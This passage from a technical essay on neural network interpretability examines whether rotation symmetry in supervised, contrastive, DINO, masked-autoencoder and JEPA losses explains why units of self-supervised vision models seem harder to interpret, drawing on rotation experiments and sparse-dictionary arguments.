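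Top-activating images don't always show the difference between original and rotated units. For some concepts, such as heads, the best rotated unit's top images still looked convincing, but the unit overlapped the concept less well across the whole dataset.

A scene classifier trained with batch normalisation also had significantly fewer detectors than the baseline, though it was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). This common technique rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard mean and spread. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, but they didn't test this. Batch normalisation doesn't rotate the axes itself, because it rescales each unit separately.

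These experiments show that rotation alone can make a layer's units look much less interpretable. The units of a label-trained network are therefore special directions in its representation, even though the loss doesn't refer to conv5. The experiments don't show that self-supervised training causes such a rotation, because all the rotated networks had learned from labels.

### Preferred axes in the backbone

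The likely reason is the activation function. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before the ReLU changes the result in a way that later layers can't undo. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) both pass through a ReLU unchanged. Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71) and (0, 1). The two vectors now differ only in length, not direction.

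Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear changes a ReLU allows later layers to undo. The only ones are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. They then repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet:

- In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet.
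- In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, the number didn't fall.
- In a ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point either, it rose.

The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. All three had learned from the same labels, so the activation function seems to make the axes special.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and gives convolutional units and the feed-forward neurons of transformers as examples. It also warns that features often fail to line up with these axes. Evidence that they partially line up comes from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which compared ResNet-20 networks trained from different random starts and found that their units matched each other better than randomly rotated units did.

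The theorem applies to the output that enters the loss, but researchers usually visualise the backbone. A SimCLR or MoCo backbone built on ResNet-50 has the same ReLUs as a supervised ResNet-50, and its final outputs are already non-negative, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its units to be harder to interpret. That agrees with the mixed detector counts, since MoCo v2 had more detectors than a supervised classifier in one study. Rotated axes could still explain SimCLR's very low count in another study, but then something other than the form of its loss must explain why MoCo v2 did so much better.

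In vision transformers, by contrast, no activation function acts on the patch tokens between blocks. Each block applies linear maps to the tokens and adds its result to them, so the weights can compensate for almost any rotation. There is therefore little reason to treat the coordinates of patch tokens as special, whether or not the model learned from labels. However, the normalisation step before each map rules out some rotations, and common optimisers such as Adam may also favour certain axes because they treat each weight separately.

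The theorem's proof applies directly to the queries and keys of a standard transformer, because attention uses only the inner products between them. This may be part of why Ghiasi and colleagues got noisy images from the keys and queries of transformers trained with labels, but recognisable ones from feed-forward neurons, which come after an activation function.

A more direct test would be to rotate the same layer in a self-supervised and a supervised network with the same architecture. If self-supervised training leaves the axes arbitrary, rotation should remove fewer detectors from the self-supervised network.

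### The axes that labels anchor

A classifier computes its class scores by multiplying its last hidden layer $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we rotate the hidden layer and adjust the weights to match, the scores don't change:

$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh$$

The loss therefore leaves a supervised network's last hidden layer as free to rotate as SimCLR's output. The supervised layer is freer overall, because the same argument works for any invertible matrix, including one that stretches the space.

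The classification loss fixes only the axes of the class scores. Suppose a network with two classes gives a goldfish photograph a score of 2 for "goldfish" and 0 for "teapot". The softmax assigns "goldfish" a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Rotating the scores by 45 degrees makes both 1.41, which lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.69.

Some methods use labels but still leave the axes arbitrary. Supervised contrastive learning treats photographs of the same class as matching pairs, but its loss still depends only on inner products, so it has the same rotation symmetry (*CCAR*, 2026). Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the symmetry from ordinary classifiers by making the last hidden layer and the class weights non-negative. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.1% to 78.6%, but they didn't measure whether the hidden units became easier to interpret.

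If labels fixed the hidden axes, two classifiers trained separately on the same data should end up with matching units. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) tested how well they match in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They tried to turn one model's representations into the other's, first by only reordering the units and flipping their signs, and then by allowing any rotation. They measured the remaining error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

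| Pair of models | Error after reordering | Error after rotation | Error after independent component analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-18, last hidden layer | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.312 |
| Masked autoencoders, average patch token | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.145 |

Rotation nearly halves the error for both pairs, so the supervised networks' axes don't look much more reproducible than the masked autoencoders'. Some improvement was inevitable, because a rotation has many more adjustable numbers than a reordering and the researchers fitted and tested it on the same images. The two pairs also differ in architecture.

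The last column shows that the data can supply preferred axes after training. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. Nelson and colleagues applied it to each model and then matched the resulting directions between models. This achieved 40% of the improvement from rotation for the ResNets and 59% for the masked autoencoders, even though they analysed each model separately. These directions aren't necessarily meaningful to people, but they are less arbitrary than the original coordinates.

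### DINO, masked reconstruction and newer methods

The argument doesn't carry over unchanged to every self-supervised method, because it depends on what enters the loss.

| Training | What enters the loss | Does rotating it leave the loss unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | A score for each class | No |
| SimCLR and MoCo | Inner products between embeddings | Yes |
| DINO | A probability for each prototype | No |
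| Masked autoencoder | The value of each missing pixel | No |

DINO trains the student to match the teacher's probability for each prototype separately. Rotating both networks' scores changes these probabilities, as in the goldfish example, and therefore changes the loss. Reordering the prototypes in the same way in both networks leaves the loss unchanged, but mixing them generally does not. In this respect DINO resembles a classifier that learns its own classes.

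Anchoring doesn't give the prototypes meanings that people would recognise. The layer below them is no more anchored than a classifier's last hidden layer, because a prototype's score is the inner product of a learned vector with the projector's output, and rotating both leaves the score unchanged. It is also unclear how consistently DINO learns the same features across training runs. *Position* (2025) notes that identifiability guarantees are mostly missing for methods that don't use contrasting examples.

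A masked autoencoder's output axes are fixed even more firmly, because each number has to match the brightness of a particular pixel. But people visualise the backbone, and the decoder reads the backbone's patch tokens through a linear map that can compensate for a rotation. Nelson and colleagues prove a more general result for models of this kind. If the decoder doesn't stretch or shrink distances much, two optimally trained backbones should agree approximately, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The result also covers the hidden layers of supervised networks, so it isn't specific to self-supervised training.

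*LeJEPA* (2025) trains a model to predict one view's embedding from another while pushing the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. This distribution is the same in every direction, so it favours no axis, and rotating the embeddings doesn't change how well they fit it. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that the embeddings don't reach this target. Some directions in a trained model therefore do differ from others, though they needn't coincide with its coordinates. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) uses a target distribution that does favour the axes, because many of its coordinates are exactly zero. This produces sparse embeddings, much as the ReLU does in non-negative contrastive learning.

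### Dictionary features and the remaining gap

A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to test the explanation, because its features don't depend on the axes. Suppose we rotate all of a layer's activations, replacing each vector $e$ with $Qe$. We can rotate the autoencoder to match, using the encoder $W_{enc}Q^\top$, the decoder $QW_{dec}$ and the offset $Qb_{pre}$. The feature activations are then

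$$\sigma\left(W_{enc}Q^\top(Qe - Qb_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right) = \sigma\left(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right) = z$$

If a layer's output $e$ is rotated to $Qe$ and its sparse dictionary is rotated to match, the feature activations stay the same, and so does their sparsity. The reconstruction becomes $Q\hat{e}$, which is as far from $Qe$ as $\hat{e}$ was from $e$, so the reconstruction error doesn't change either. The best dictionary for the rotated layer is therefore a rotated copy of the best dictionary for the original, and each feature has the same top-activating images, heatmaps and synthetic images in both. Two real training runs of the dictionary could still differ, but they can differ without any rotation too.

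Colin and colleagues used dictionary features throughout their six-model study, which should have removed any difference caused by rotated axes. People still located the supervised ViT-B's features more easily than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3. The orientation of the axes therefore didn't cause that gap, and it isn't the main reason people find self-supervised models harder to interpret.

Gram anchoring, the step that preserves local detail in DINOv3, compares only the inner products between patch tokens. Like SimCLR's loss, it is unaffected by rotation, so it can't have given the model better axes. If it made DINOv3's features easier to locate than DINOv2's, it must have changed something that rotation doesn't affect, such as how far a feature's activation spreads across the image.

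Rotation remains a plausible part of the problem wherever researchers study single units. It could explain why small sets of neurons accounted for less of the class score in DINOv2 than in a supervised ViT, and why dictionary features narrowed the difference. Superposition could also explain these results, because a dictionary can help with both rotation and superposition. Independent component analysis could help to tell them apart, because it can find better axes for a layer but can't find more features than the layer has coordinates. If the axes it found in DINOv2 were as clear as the dictionary features, superposition wouldn't be needed to explain the results.
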